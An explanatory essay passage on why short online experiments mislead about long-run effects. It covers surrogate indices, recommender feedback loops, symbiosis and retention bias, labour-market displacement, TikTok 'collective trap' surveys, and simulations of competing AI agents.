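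A prediction from a surrogate index can also look more certain than it is. The index captures only part of the variation in the long-run outcome, so predicted outcomes vary less than real ones, which narrows the margin of error. That margin also leaves out error from confounding and from effects that don't pass through the short-term measures.

### Learning from past experiments

Workshop participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, because the short-run changes then come from random assignment rather than users' habits. A company using this method treats each experiment as one data point and fits a formula that relates long-run effects to short-run effects. It needs at least as many long experiments as there are short-run measures in the formula, and few companies have that many.

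The simplest analysis of these data points is also biased. If a test group happens to contain unusually active people, both its short-run and long-run results will be too high, even if the new version does nothing. Analysts can show this with placebo experiments, in which they randomly relabel users as treated or untreated. The short-run and long-run "effects" then rise and fall together, although the true effects are zero. One solution is to randomly split each experiment's users into two halves, measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other, and relate the two across experiments. Both halves have the same true effects, but their chance differences are independent.

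Companies can also compare decision rules directly by checking which would have led to the best long-run results in past tests. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix did this with 123 past tests of changes meant to increase engagement. A new combination of short-run measures did better than the existing one, and Netflix has since calculated it for 257 tests. This approach requires future tests to resemble past ones, but the long-run effect doesn't have to pass entirely through the short-run measures.

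### When the treatment never stops

Athey and her co-authors designed the surrogate index for a treatment that ends. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a job training programme that affects later earnings and an eight-week newspaper promotion that affects revenue over three years. But a new ranking algorithm continues after the test. Two people may have behaved identically in the first week, but if one will see clickbait for the next two years and the other won't, their later outcomes will differ. First-week measures can't capture the effects of clickbait that hasn't been shown yet, so full mediation fails.

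Let 1 stand for a period with the new version and 0 for a period without it. If the test lasts for E periods and the future for F periods, the ordinary surrogate index estimates the carryover from a temporary treatment:

E[Y(1 for E periods, then 0 for F periods)] − E[Y(0 throughout)]

The company wants to know the effect of a permanent change:

E[Y(1 throughout)] − E[Y(0 throughout)]

The effect that remains after a short experiment can be very different from the effect of a permanent change. Kohavi and colleagues followed users after a 47-day Bing experiment ended and found that the carryover in sessions per user disappeared in about three weeks. A surrogate index that predicted this carryover perfectly would give an effect of zero a month after the experiment, but Microsoft still wouldn't know how many sessions a permanent change would add or remove.

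The WeChat study tries to solve this problem by predicting one period at a time. Using only the test data, the researchers estimate a rule for how each week's behaviour depends on behaviour in earlier weeks, with separate rules for people with and without the new version. They apply each group's rule to its latest week to predict the next, then apply it to that prediction to get the week after, and so on. The treated group's rule comes from people still using the new version, so it includes the effect of continuing treatment. The method assumes that the surrogates carry all the relevant effects of earlier treatment from one period to the next and that the rules stay the same over time. The method's main version also assumes linear relationships.

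The published version of *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* tests the method on two experiments in WeChat's search function. The first put shortcuts to recently used apps in the search history of about 667,000 people for seven weeks, with a control group of about the same size. The outcome was how many days a week people searched. The effect rose sharply for two weeks and then levelled off. Using data from the first two weeks, the method predicted an effect of 1.347 in week seven, and the measured effect was 1.278. The second experiment showed trending topics in the search box and included 3.6 million people for 20 weeks. Its effect fluctuated without a clear trend for seven weeks and declined steadily after week eight. WeChat decided not to launch the feature.

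The simplest alternative is to assume that the average effect so far will continue. The table compares the two approaches over the remaining weeks of each experiment. Mean squared error combines systematic bias with random variation. Lower is better for both measures.

| Weeks of data used | Bias, new method | Bias, constant effect | Mean squared error, new method | Mean squared error, constant effect |
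|---|---|---|---|---|
| App shortcuts: 2 | 0.087 | 0.479 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| App shortcuts: 3 | 0.199 | 0.401 | 0.324 | 0.263 |
| App shortcuts: 4 | 0.165 | 0.393 | 0.314 | 0.243 |
| Trending topics: 8 | 0.098 | 0.274 | 0.233 | 0.106 |
| Trending topics: 9 | 0.048 | 0.272 | 0.136 | 0.103 |
| Trending topics: 10 | 0.158 | 0.258 | 0.201 | 0.096 |

The researchers report that their method reduced bias by an average of 59.8 percent relative to their baseline methods, without increasing mean squared error. In their own figures, however, its error is higher than that of the constant-effect assumption in five of the six comparisons. The new method is closer to the truth on average, but its individual predictions vary more, partly because an error in one predicted week carries into the next. It predicted the decline in the second experiment, which the constant-effect assumption cannot do, but the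 forecasts in the table began after eight to ten weeks, around the time the decline started. These two experiments were the only long tests of a single change that WeChat Search ran during the study period.

In *Beyond the Experiment Window*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues developed another method for predicting long-term effects, this time for search rankings at Airbnb. They assume that a ranking algorithm affects bookings only through the list of results people see, so they can use records from old algorithms to predict responses to a new one. In simulations, they used shorter tests to estimate the effect of twelve weeks of continued use. Their method was less biased than an ordinary surrogate index, but they had generated the simulated data to satisfy their main assumption. The estimates became biased when they left out influences that change over time, such as how strongly a user intended to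 book.

### What happens when teams aim at the surrogate

All these methods rely on data from changes that people have already made. A participant in the 2026 workshop described how a company might find that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and a team might then send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement would rise because a notification arrived that day. In the earlier experiments, it rose because people found the product more useful, which was why it predicted day-60 engagement.

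A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the short-run effect of each change is the sum of a useful part, which lasts, and an empty part, which doesn't. The two parts vary independently across changes, each with a mean of zero. If the useful part has a variance of 1 and the empty part a variance of 0.25, each point of short-run effect predicts 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 points of lasting effect. Now suppose the team discovers tricks like the weekly notification, and the variance of the empty part rises to 4. The correct factor falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A team that still uses 0.8 will overestimate the lasting benefit of its changes by a factor of four on average, and if it picks the highest scorers from many candidates, it will tend to pick the tricks.

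Only new long-run data can show that the factor has changed. Facebook's notification experiment provided such data, since a team judging the filter by its early effect on time spent would have rejected it. Sigerson and colleagues recommend running at least a few long experiments to check a surrogate, even if those are too few to build one.

### Small losses that add up

A company that optimizes a product also makes the launch decision many times. Suppose each of 100 launches raises clicks but lowers the number of people still active a year later by 0.05 percent. After all 100, the number of active people is about 4.9 percent lower than it would have been (0.9995^100 = 0.951). Kohavi and colleagues quote an estimate that Google ran about 12,000 experiments in 2009 and that about 10 percent led to changes. At that pace, a company would make 100 launches in about a month.

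The example assumes that every launch lowers long-run activity. If each launch were equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.05 percent, the total after 100 launches would typically be within about half a percent of zero. Losses accumulate when changes that improve the objective tend to harm the other outcome. Many participants in the earlier workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had seen negative relationships between content quality and predicted engagement, and a 2019 internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality. A team that launches whatever raises engagement could therefore lose a little quality each time.

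No ordinary test would detect these losses individually. If the standard deviation of the outcome equals its mean, a company needs about 63 million users in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a loss of 0.05 percent at the usual significance level. To detect the combined loss of 4.9 percent, it needs only about 6,600 users in each group, provided that one group stays on the old system through all 100 launches.

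## A sleep reminder on a short-video platform: when the recommender learns from the test

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign urging people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that the campaign increased late-night use, and that use was still higher eight weeks after it ended. They think the platform's recommender learned from people's reactions to the clips. In Google's ad experiments, users learned to respond differently to the same ads, but here the recommender may also have changed what people saw.

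The platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its registered users to the treatment group. Its recommender scores candidate videos for each user by predicting how long the user will watch and whether they will like or share the video, then shows the highest-scoring ones. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to the scores of the reminder clips for users in the treatment group. Even with the bonus, a clip might not rank high enough to appear, and the bonus ended once a user had received a reminder clip. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group, all active on the first day.

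About 18.5 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18 percent more time overall. At the platform's average use of 1.8 hours a day, the overall increase is a little over two minutes. Night use was still 6.9 percent higher one week after the campaign and 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week. The increase in total use dropped to just under 1 percent and was no longer statistically significant after week six.

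These averages include people in the treatment group who never received a reminder. If the assignment affected people only through the clips, those who received a reminder because of the bonus used the app 93 percent more at night during the campaign. That is a surprisingly large increase from a single clip, since an average user gets about 3,200 videos in eight days.

### Forced exploration

A recommender explores when it shows content whose appeal to a user is uncertain, and exploits when it shows what has worked before. If it underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows them any, so it collects little evidence that could correct the mistake. Luo and colleagues argue that the bonus forced the recommender to explore. People watched the clips, even though the message was to stop watching. The recommender learned from this that there was demand for celebrity content,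 and went on to serve more of it and of related material.

Their model has three steps. Before the campaign, the system shows a share m₀ of celebrity content, while the share that would suit the user best is θ. During the campaign, the user's behaviour provides new evidence, and the system's estimate moves to

m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

where ω is the weight of the new evidence. After the campaign, the system changes the feed only if the estimate has moved by more than a threshold Δ, which represents the cost of retraining and other obstacles to frequent changes. The condition is ω|θ − m₀| > Δ. Luo and colleagues call the range in which nothing changes the "inaction zone".

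Suppose θ is 0.6, m₀ is 0.3 and Δ is 0.1. Ordinary use provides weak evidence, with ω = 0.1, so the estimate moves by 0.03 and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.15 and the system raises the share of celebrity content to 0.45. The share stays at that level after the bonus ends, and the user watches more because it is closer to what they like.

### Did the recommender learn, or did the users?

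Google isolated what users had learned by showing both groups the same ads. That isn't possible with a personalized feed. After the campaign, the same algorithm served both groups, but it had different data about them, so it could show them different videos. The lasting increase could come from people's habits, the recommender, or both.

The evidence that the recommender changed comes mainly from the mix of videos it served. Luo and colleagues sorted videos into 38 categories and measured how often each had appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in people's feeds before the experiment. Categories that had appeared alongside it more often gained a larger share of recommendations. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos rose by 3.9 percent and that of anime by 2.5 percent, while that of videos about books fell by 2.4 percent.

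The clips might also have worked as advertising that made people want more celebrity content. If so, the share of recommended videos that people played should have risen most in celebrity-related categories. It rose in almost all categories, and the increase had no significant relationship with how closely a category was connected to celebrities. Time spent on live streams, which the platform recommends separately, didn't change. This counts against the idea that people had grown fonder of the app or become used to staying up to use it.

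Other results fit the explanation less well. The share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6 percent after the campaign, much less than the share of games. The recommender also uses the time of day, so people who use the app later at night may get more games and anime even if it has learned nothing new about them. The category figures are daily totals, so they can't rule this out. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system would have most to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance.

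The daily analyses also treat each user's days as independent observations, which makes the results look more precise than they are. For total use during the campaign, the margin of error is about two and a half times wider when each user is treated as one observation. The increase is still clear with the wider margin, but the smaller shifts between categories are less certain. A more direct test of whether the recommender caused the lasting increase would exclude the campaign week from the training data for a random half of the treatment group. If it did, the increase should disappear in that half.

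The reminder may have worked as intended for some people. Among those who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, night use was about 2 percent lower in the treatment group, although the difference was only marginally significant.

### When both groups train the same model

Because the platform trains its recommender on data from all its users, reactions in the treatment group may also have changed what the control group saw. This would have narrowed the gap between the groups, so Luo and colleagues describe their estimates as lower bounds.

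Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, use the term symbiosis bias for the general problem, in which each algorithm in a test performs differently because it trains on data produced by the other. They found signs of it in a large test that assigned whole countries to one of two algorithms, one of which recommended more newly published content. People in the control countries also watched more new content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those in the treated countries. The researchers compared behaviour before and during the test, so the correlation could have other causes.

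The bias doesn't always make effects look smaller. Suppose each version's score is the sum of two parts, one for how well it uses the data it has and one for the training value of the data it generates. The old version often shows unfamiliar videos. This reduces viewing somewhat, so it scores 10 on the first part, but its data are worth 4 to any algorithm that trains on them. The new version shows only safe choices and scores 12, but its data are worth only 1. During the test, both versions train on the pooled data.

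| Share of users with the new version | Value of pooled data | Score of old version | Score of new version | Measured effect | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 14.0 | | | 14.0 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 13.7 | 15.7 | +2 | 13.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 12.5 | 14.5 | +2 | 13.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 | | 13.0 | | 13.0 |

The new version appears better by 2, but releasing it to everyone lowers the score by 1. During the test, it benefits from the old version's exploration without bearing the loss in score it causes. The bias is the value of the old version's data minus the value of the new version's, or 4 − 1 = 3. If the two versions swapped roles, the test would show a loss of 2 for a change that would raise the score by 1 if released to everyone.

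*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* proves a similar result for bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. A "greedy" algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, so its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of choices. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its expected losses stay below a fixed limit, and the test wrongly favors it. If an algorithm is worse because it explores too much, a test with shared data still identifies the better one, at least for the two standard families of algorithms in the proof.

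Zheng and Zhao report that some changes to Roblox's ranking formula produced small gains in tests and larger ones after launch, which fits their view that small tests favour the old version. The greedy algorithm produces the opposite error, so a company can't correct all its results in the same direction. As it gives the new version to a larger share of users, it can watch for a fall in the average over all users as a warning sign. In the table, that average falls from 13.9 to 13.5, even though the new version stays 2 points ahead. A real company would also have to rule out other reasons for the fall, such as the season.

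Pooling can distort a test even if neither version explores more than the other. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a platform that ranks videos by a weighted sum of two predictions, how likely the user is to finish the video and how long they will watch. A version that puts more weight on watching time recommends more long videos. Suppose long videos make up 20 percent of what the old version shows and 60 percent of what the new one shows. In a test with equal groups, 40 percent of the pooled data come from long videos, a mix that neither version would produce alone. Both versions then make different predictions than they would at full rollout.

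Si proposes weighting the data differently for each version. In this example, a long video in the pool has a 75 percent chance of coming from the new version, compared with 50 percent for videos overall, so it gets a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 in the new version's training data. A short video gets a weight of two thirds. Long videos then make up 60 percent of the weighted data, as they would if everyone had the new version. In practice, the company has to estimate these probabilities from many features of each video and user. Si tested the method only in simulations.

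### What it costs to keep the groups apart

The most direct solution is to train each version only on data from its own users. But each version then has less data than it would at full rollout, and the loss may hurt one more than the other. If halving the data halves its benefit in the example from the table, the old version scores 10 + 2 = 12 and the new one 12 + 0.5 = 12.5. The measured effect falls from +2 to +0.5, which still has the wrong sign. When only a tenth of users have the new version, it also has far less data than the old one. A company can avoid this imbalance by comparing two groups of equal size, each with its own model, and leaving everyone else out of the comparison, but it still has to train and store an extra model for every test.

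Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, tried a compromise between pooling the two groups' data and separating it at Dable, a company that bids for advertising space in online auctions. They kept a record from the other group only if the model in training would have made a similar choice. In a simulation, they measured how far each model's choices strayed from those of a model that had served all users and trained only on its own data. Compared with pooling, separating the data reduced this distance by a factor of 8. Also keeping the 22 percent of the other group's records in which both models would have picked the same ad reduced it by a factor of 13 compared with pooling.

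Their live test is less informative because it compared models for only three days with a single advertiser, and the margins of error were wide. The filter that best preserved the cost per click kept records based on bid size, but it had done no better than pooling in the simulation.

Another approach is to assign each cluster of similar users, such as a country, to a single version. A model learns about a user mostly from people with similar tastes, so most of the relevant data come from the version that user is assigned to. If 80 percent of the value in the example comes from the user's own cluster and the rest from the pool, the measured effect is −0.4, which at least has the right sign. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, clustering reduced the bias less than separate data did, but it didn't add a new bias by leaving each model less data to learn from. The estimates were less precise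 because a test that assigns whole countries has far fewer independent units than one that assigns individual users.

Even when the groups have separate training data, they usually share a catalogue. When one version helps a new video find an audience, the video may become more prominent for the other group too. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes experiments that divide the videos as well as the users, for example by letting 5 percent of users explore 5 percent of the videos. This keeps the ratio of users to videos the same as at full rollout, but gives each user a much smaller catalogue.

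Companies can also give everyone the old version for a while, then the new one, and keep alternating. The two versions never run at the same time, but each period starts with a model that has trained on data from the last one. If the sleep reminder did change the recommender for eight weeks or more, alternating every week would have mixed the effects of the two versions. Demand also varies between periods, and half the time every user has a version the company has not yet approved.

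### Users who have not left yet

Even a test without symbiosis bias can mislead if it starts soon after a change, because most of its participants joined and stayed under the old algorithm. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, examines this problem in a theoretical model. The same number of new people join each month, and people who leave never return. A user's chance of leaving in a given month is

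(1 − q)(1 − e)

where q is the quality of the recommendations for that user's segment and e is a personal tendency to stay, which the recommender can't observe. The system reaches a steady state when as many people leave each month as join. After a change in the algorithm, it goes through a transition to a new steady state.

In Ma's main example, half of new users belong to a segment that gets poor recommendations and half to one that gets good ones. A new algorithm raises quality from 0.25 to 0.44 for the first segment and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for the second. The table gives the number of users in each steady state as a multiple of the number who join each month.

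| | Old steady state | New steady state |
|---|---|---|
| Segment with poor recommendations | 1.78 | 2.37 |
| Segment with good recommendations | 5.33 | 4.49 |
| Total | 7.11 | 6.86 |

The platform eventually loses 3.5 percent of its users, but at first it grows. In the first month, 97 people leave for every 100 who join, and the total stays above its old level until the seventh month. People with poor recommendations used to leave quickly, so keeping more of them raises the total almost at once. People with good recommendations rarely leave, and a slightly higher departure rate takes many months to shrink such a large group. A six-month test could therefore lead the platform to adopt an algorithm that permanently reduces its number of users.

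This reversal requires the poorly served segment's proportional gain to be more than nine times the well-served segment's proportional loss. The model also assumes that people who leave don't come back and that the algorithm doesn't affect how many people join. Perhaps few changes meet these conditions, which would fit the view in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop that sign reversals are rare.

A longer test can follow the transition if it assigns new users to the groups as they join, as Pandora's did. The sleep-reminder study followed only people who were active on the first day, so it can't show whether the campaign changed who joined or stayed afterwards. But a longer test doesn't remove symbiosis bias. In the invented example with pooled data, the new version would still appear 2 points better after a year. To deal with both problems, a company would have to keep the groups' data apart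 for the whole transition, which could mean training two models side by side for many months.

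## Job counselling in France and boosted posts on a social network: when everyone is treated

The two groups in a test can affect each other through competition as well as through pooled training data. When a treated person gets a job, a customer or a reader's attention, an untreated person may lose it, and an ordinary test then counts that loss as part of the treatment's benefit.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured such losses among young job seekers in France. From 2007, private agencies offered intensive counselling to graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Each client was supposed to meet their caseworker every week. An agency received its full fee only if the client signed a contract for more than six months and was still employed six months later.

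The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar areas. In each group, they randomly chose which area would offer counselling to none of the eligible job seekers, and which would offer it to 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. They then randomly selected that share of people within each area. This is two-stage randomization. Let T(p) be the average outcome of treated people when a share p is treated, and U(p) that of untreated people. Three different effects can then be defined:

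Test effect = T(p) − U(p)

Spillover on untreated people = U(p) − U(0)

Full-rollout effect = T(1) − U(0)

A test in a single area can estimate only the first. Estimating the other two requires areas with different shares. Because the shares were assigned at random, the areas without counselling show what would have happened in the other areas without the programme.

### A queue for 400 jobs

Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people queue in random order for 400 jobs, and an agency's help moves a person to the front.

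| People helped | Helped people who get a job | Others who get a job | Gap in the test | All people who get a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 40% | | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | 33% | +67 points | 40% |
| 250 | 100% | 20% | +80 points | 40% |
| 500 | 80% | 0% | +80 points | 40% |
| 750 | 53% | 0% | +53 points | 40% |
| 1,000 | 40% | | | 40% |

The help creates no jobs, but in a test on a tenth of the queue, the helped people's job-finding rate is 67 points higher than the others'. That gap is the 60 points the helped people gained plus the 7 the others lost. Expanding the programme to a quarter or half of the queue widens the gap, so managers who watched only the gap would have no reason to stop. A smaller test would mislead them too, because if the agency helped just one person, the others would lose almost nothing but the gap would still be 60 points. Comparing the whole queue with a second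 queue where nobody is helped would show that the overall rate stays at 40 percent.

### What the French experiment found

Crépon and colleagues compared outcomes eight months after assignment for 11,806 people who had not reported having a job at the start. About 37 percent of people in areas without the programme had a stable job, meaning a permanent contract or a fixed-term contract of at least six months. The table gives differences in percentage points.

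| Comparison | Long fixed-term contract | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| People offered counselling, compared with others in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| People not offered it in those areas, compared with areas without counselling | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| People offered it, compared with areas without counselling | +1.0 | +0.3 |

An ordinary test would have given the results in the first row, where both gains are statistically significant. The evidence for the losses in the middle row is weaker. The drop in stable jobs is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the drop in long fixed-term contracts isn't significant at all. Neither net gain in the last row is significant.

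The results for each share show a less clear pattern. The next table shows changes in stable employment relative to areas without counselling. The last column is the average over everyone eligible, calculated from the other two.

| Share offered counselling | People not offered it | People offered it | Everyone eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.2 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| 50% | −2.6 | −3.1 | −2.9 |
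| 75% | −3.9 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| 100% | | +2.0 | +2.0 |

People who weren't offered counselling lose more as the share treated grows, as we would expect if job seekers compete for the same jobs, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out a constant loss. The last row seems to favour the programme. The gain of 2.0 points isn't statistically significant, but the corresponding gain of 2.5 points in long fixed-term contracts is.

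However, that row doesn't show what would happen if every job seeker got counselling. Eligible graduates made up only about 19 percent of young job seekers on average, and fewer than half of those offered counselling took it up. Even where everyone eligible got an offer, the programme may have helped them get jobs that less educated or more recently unemployed people would otherwise have got. The researchers had no data on whether this happened.

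The losses were larger where jobs were scarce. During the recession, people in high-unemployment areas who were not offered counselling were 7.7 points less likely to have a stable job than they would have been without the programme. In other places and periods, the estimated loss was 0.9 points. The loss also differed between men and women, which was less expected. It was 4.3 points among men but only 1.0 point, and not significant, among women. The researchers found no solid explanation for this difference.

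Counting the losses among people who weren't counselled eliminates the programme's estimated gain in jobs. The comparison within areas implies that counselling 1,000 people leads to 57 additional stable jobs, while the comparison with areas without counselling lowers this to 36. But for every 1,000 participants, about 2,300 eligible people in the same areas didn't take part, and a loss of 2.1 points among them amounts to 48 jobs. The point estimate is a net loss of 12 jobs, although zero is well within the margin of error. The gap in stable employment between people with and without an offer of counselling also shrank to 1.0 point by twelve months and was no longer significant.

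### Multiplying every score by sixteen

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) studies competition for attention on Twitter. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter's ranking system gave 16 times the usual score to posts from about 1.6 million randomly chosen users, which could move a post from 300th to 100th place in someone's feed. Another 3.2 million users were the control group. Users could see the likes, retweets and replies they received, but not how often Twitter showed their posts.

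Boosted users received an average of 724 such engagements, compared with 269 in the control group. The median was 8 in both groups, so a minority of accounts got most of the increase. In the two weeks after the boost ended, boosted users spent about six more minutes on Twitter, an increase of 1 percent. They also posted slightly more and liked more of other people's posts.

Only about 0.8 percent of Twitter's active users got the boost, so it pushed the control group's posts down very little. This makes the comparison between the groups more accurate, but Mummalaneni and colleagues don't use the six minutes to predict the effect of boosting everyone. If Twitter multiplied everyone's scores by 16, every feed would keep the same order and nobody would gain any attention, so the effect would be zero, as in the queue.

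They instead estimate how a user responds to one additional engagement, which they argue carries over to other ranking policies. Dividing the six minutes by the 456 additional engagements gives less than one second per engagement. That ratio gives the most weight to accounts whose engagement rose the most. The researchers' preferred model, which lets the response differ between users, gives an average of 8.4 seconds.

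These estimates can help with a different question: what happens if Twitter shifts a fixed amount of attention between users? Let θᵢ be the extra minutes user i spends on Twitter after one more engagement, and Δeᵢ the change in the number of engagements that user gets. The total change in time spent is

Σ θᵢΔeᵢ, with Σ Δeᵢ = 0

If everyone responded equally, moving engagements from some users to others would not change the total time spent. But the most responsive 1 percent of users spend an estimated 2.36 more minutes for each additional engagement, compared with 0.12 for everyone else. The researchers calculate that one more engagement for each of these 48,716 people would add about 115,000 minutes. Taking those engagements from other users would subtract about 5,800 minutes, leaving a net gain of about 109,000.

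So a boost for everyone would achieve nothing, while a targeted one might increase use even though attention is limited. The calculation assumes that losing an engagement reduces activity as much as gaining one increases it, which the experiment didn't test. Some of the highest estimates are probably high by chance, which would make the gain look too large. Mummalaneni and colleagues also warn that readers might enjoy their feeds less if Twitter chose posts to benefit the people who wrote them. Over time, a new ranking could also change what people post.

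### Students who would pay for TikTok to disappear

A product can also affect people who don't use it. In 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students about leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). The researchers could carry out the students' choices for real money, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly. The researchers told them that a large-scale deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

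| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted for leaving when the other participants at their university had been asked to leave for money | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for all participants, themselves included, to leave | $24 | $6 |

These amounts are averages, and about 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave. In a 2026 policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, the researchers report that the average for TikTok rises to $43 when it includes students who didn't use the app.

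Paying randomly chosen individuals to deactivate their accounts could not reveal this preference. Let u(x, X) be a student's wellbeing, where x is 1 if the student uses TikTok and 0 otherwise, and X is the share of others who use it. An individual deactivation experiment measures

u(1, X) − u(0, X)

Everyone else stays on TikTok in both terms. To find out whether the student benefits from TikTok's existence, one needs

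u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

The two differ by u(0, X), the wellbeing of someone who stays off TikTok while others use it. The averages of +$55 and −$24 imply a value of about −$79. TikTok can therefore be worth $55 to each student while the others use it, and still leave the average student worse off than if nobody used it. Students who kept using a platform they wished didn't exist most often gave fear of missing out as the reason.

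The dollar amounts are less certain than the distinction between the two questions. Only 57 percent of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey, chose to take part in the deactivation study. The amounts also depend on what students expected life without the apps to be like. On average, students thought there was about a 45 percent chance that the large-scale Instagram deactivation would happen, though those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The same questions about map apps produced a clearly positive value for the apps' existence, so the survey format is less likely to have created the negative values.

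### When a small test understates the gain

The fall from $55 to $39 shows that having TikTok matters more when other people have it too. A small test of a product like this can underestimate the increase in use. Suppose a messaging app adds group video calls. Each user with the feature makes 0.1 extra visits a week, plus 1 extra visit multiplied by the share of their friends who also have it.

If a random tenth of users get the feature, about a tenth of each person's friends have it, and the test measures a gain of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 visits. After full rollout the gain is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 visits, more than five times as large. A company that needed a gain of at least half a visit to cover its costs would wrongly abandon the feature. If it gave the feature to whole groups of friends, so that 80 percent of each treated person's friends had it, the test would measure a gain of 0.9 visits.

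Such a test would measure use correctly but might still mislead the company about whether people benefit. Visits could rise because calls are more enjoyable with more friends, or because people without the feature get left out. The students would accept less money to leave TikTok if others left too, but this doesn't separate the explanations either. They might accept less because TikTok would be less entertaining without the others, or because they would be less lonely off it.

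### One AI agent each, or one for everyone

AI agents that act for different people may also compete. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated situations in which several users' requests draw on the same limited resource. In one version, a single agent served everyone. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. The table shows results for two of the five models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

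| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Limited time to add code before a deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Full calendar at a clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth setting, users' agents placed a group order or booked a trip together, and one user had a particular request. A single agent fulfilled it about twice as often as separate agents did. With separate agents, the request was almost always sent to the agent that completed the purchase, but in a third to half of cases that agent hadn't received it by the time it paid.

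With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent as teams grew from four to sixteen. In teams of eight or sixteen, separate agents did worse, relative to what was achievable, than an agent whose user had no competitors. A company that tested its assistant with one user at a time would miss this problem.

The simulations show that such failures can happen and let the researchers test remedies under the same conditions. In the clinic, the success of separate Opus 5 agents rose to 95 percent when they were instructed to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. They did better than the single agent, which hadn't received those instructions. The disadvantage of separate agents therefore depends heavily on how people set them up.

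The results can't show how often real clinics or offices would have these problems, because Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios so that requests would conflict. For the computing budget, they also decided how much each completed job was worth. They didn't include a version in which people made the arrangements themselves, or one in which only some users had agents, so the simulations don't estimate the effect of going from nobody having an agent to everyone having one.

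AI agents can also be poor substitutes for people in a simulation. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

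## Switching feed algorithms off and on: Facebook and Instagram in 2020, X in 2023

Twitter's boost changed how its ranking algorithm scored posts from certain users. A more drastic experiment removes the ranking and shows people posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. American lawmakers have long blamed algorithmic feeds for political division, so researchers have tested whether a chronological feed changes people's political views. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram moved people from the algorithmic feed they were used to onto a chronological one, and a later experiment on X switched people in both directions.

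### Three months of chronological feeds

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports on the first experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). A random part of each sample got a chronological feed, and the rest kept the usual ranking. Meta, which owns both platforms, supplied the data and could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. The academic lead authors had the final say over what they published.

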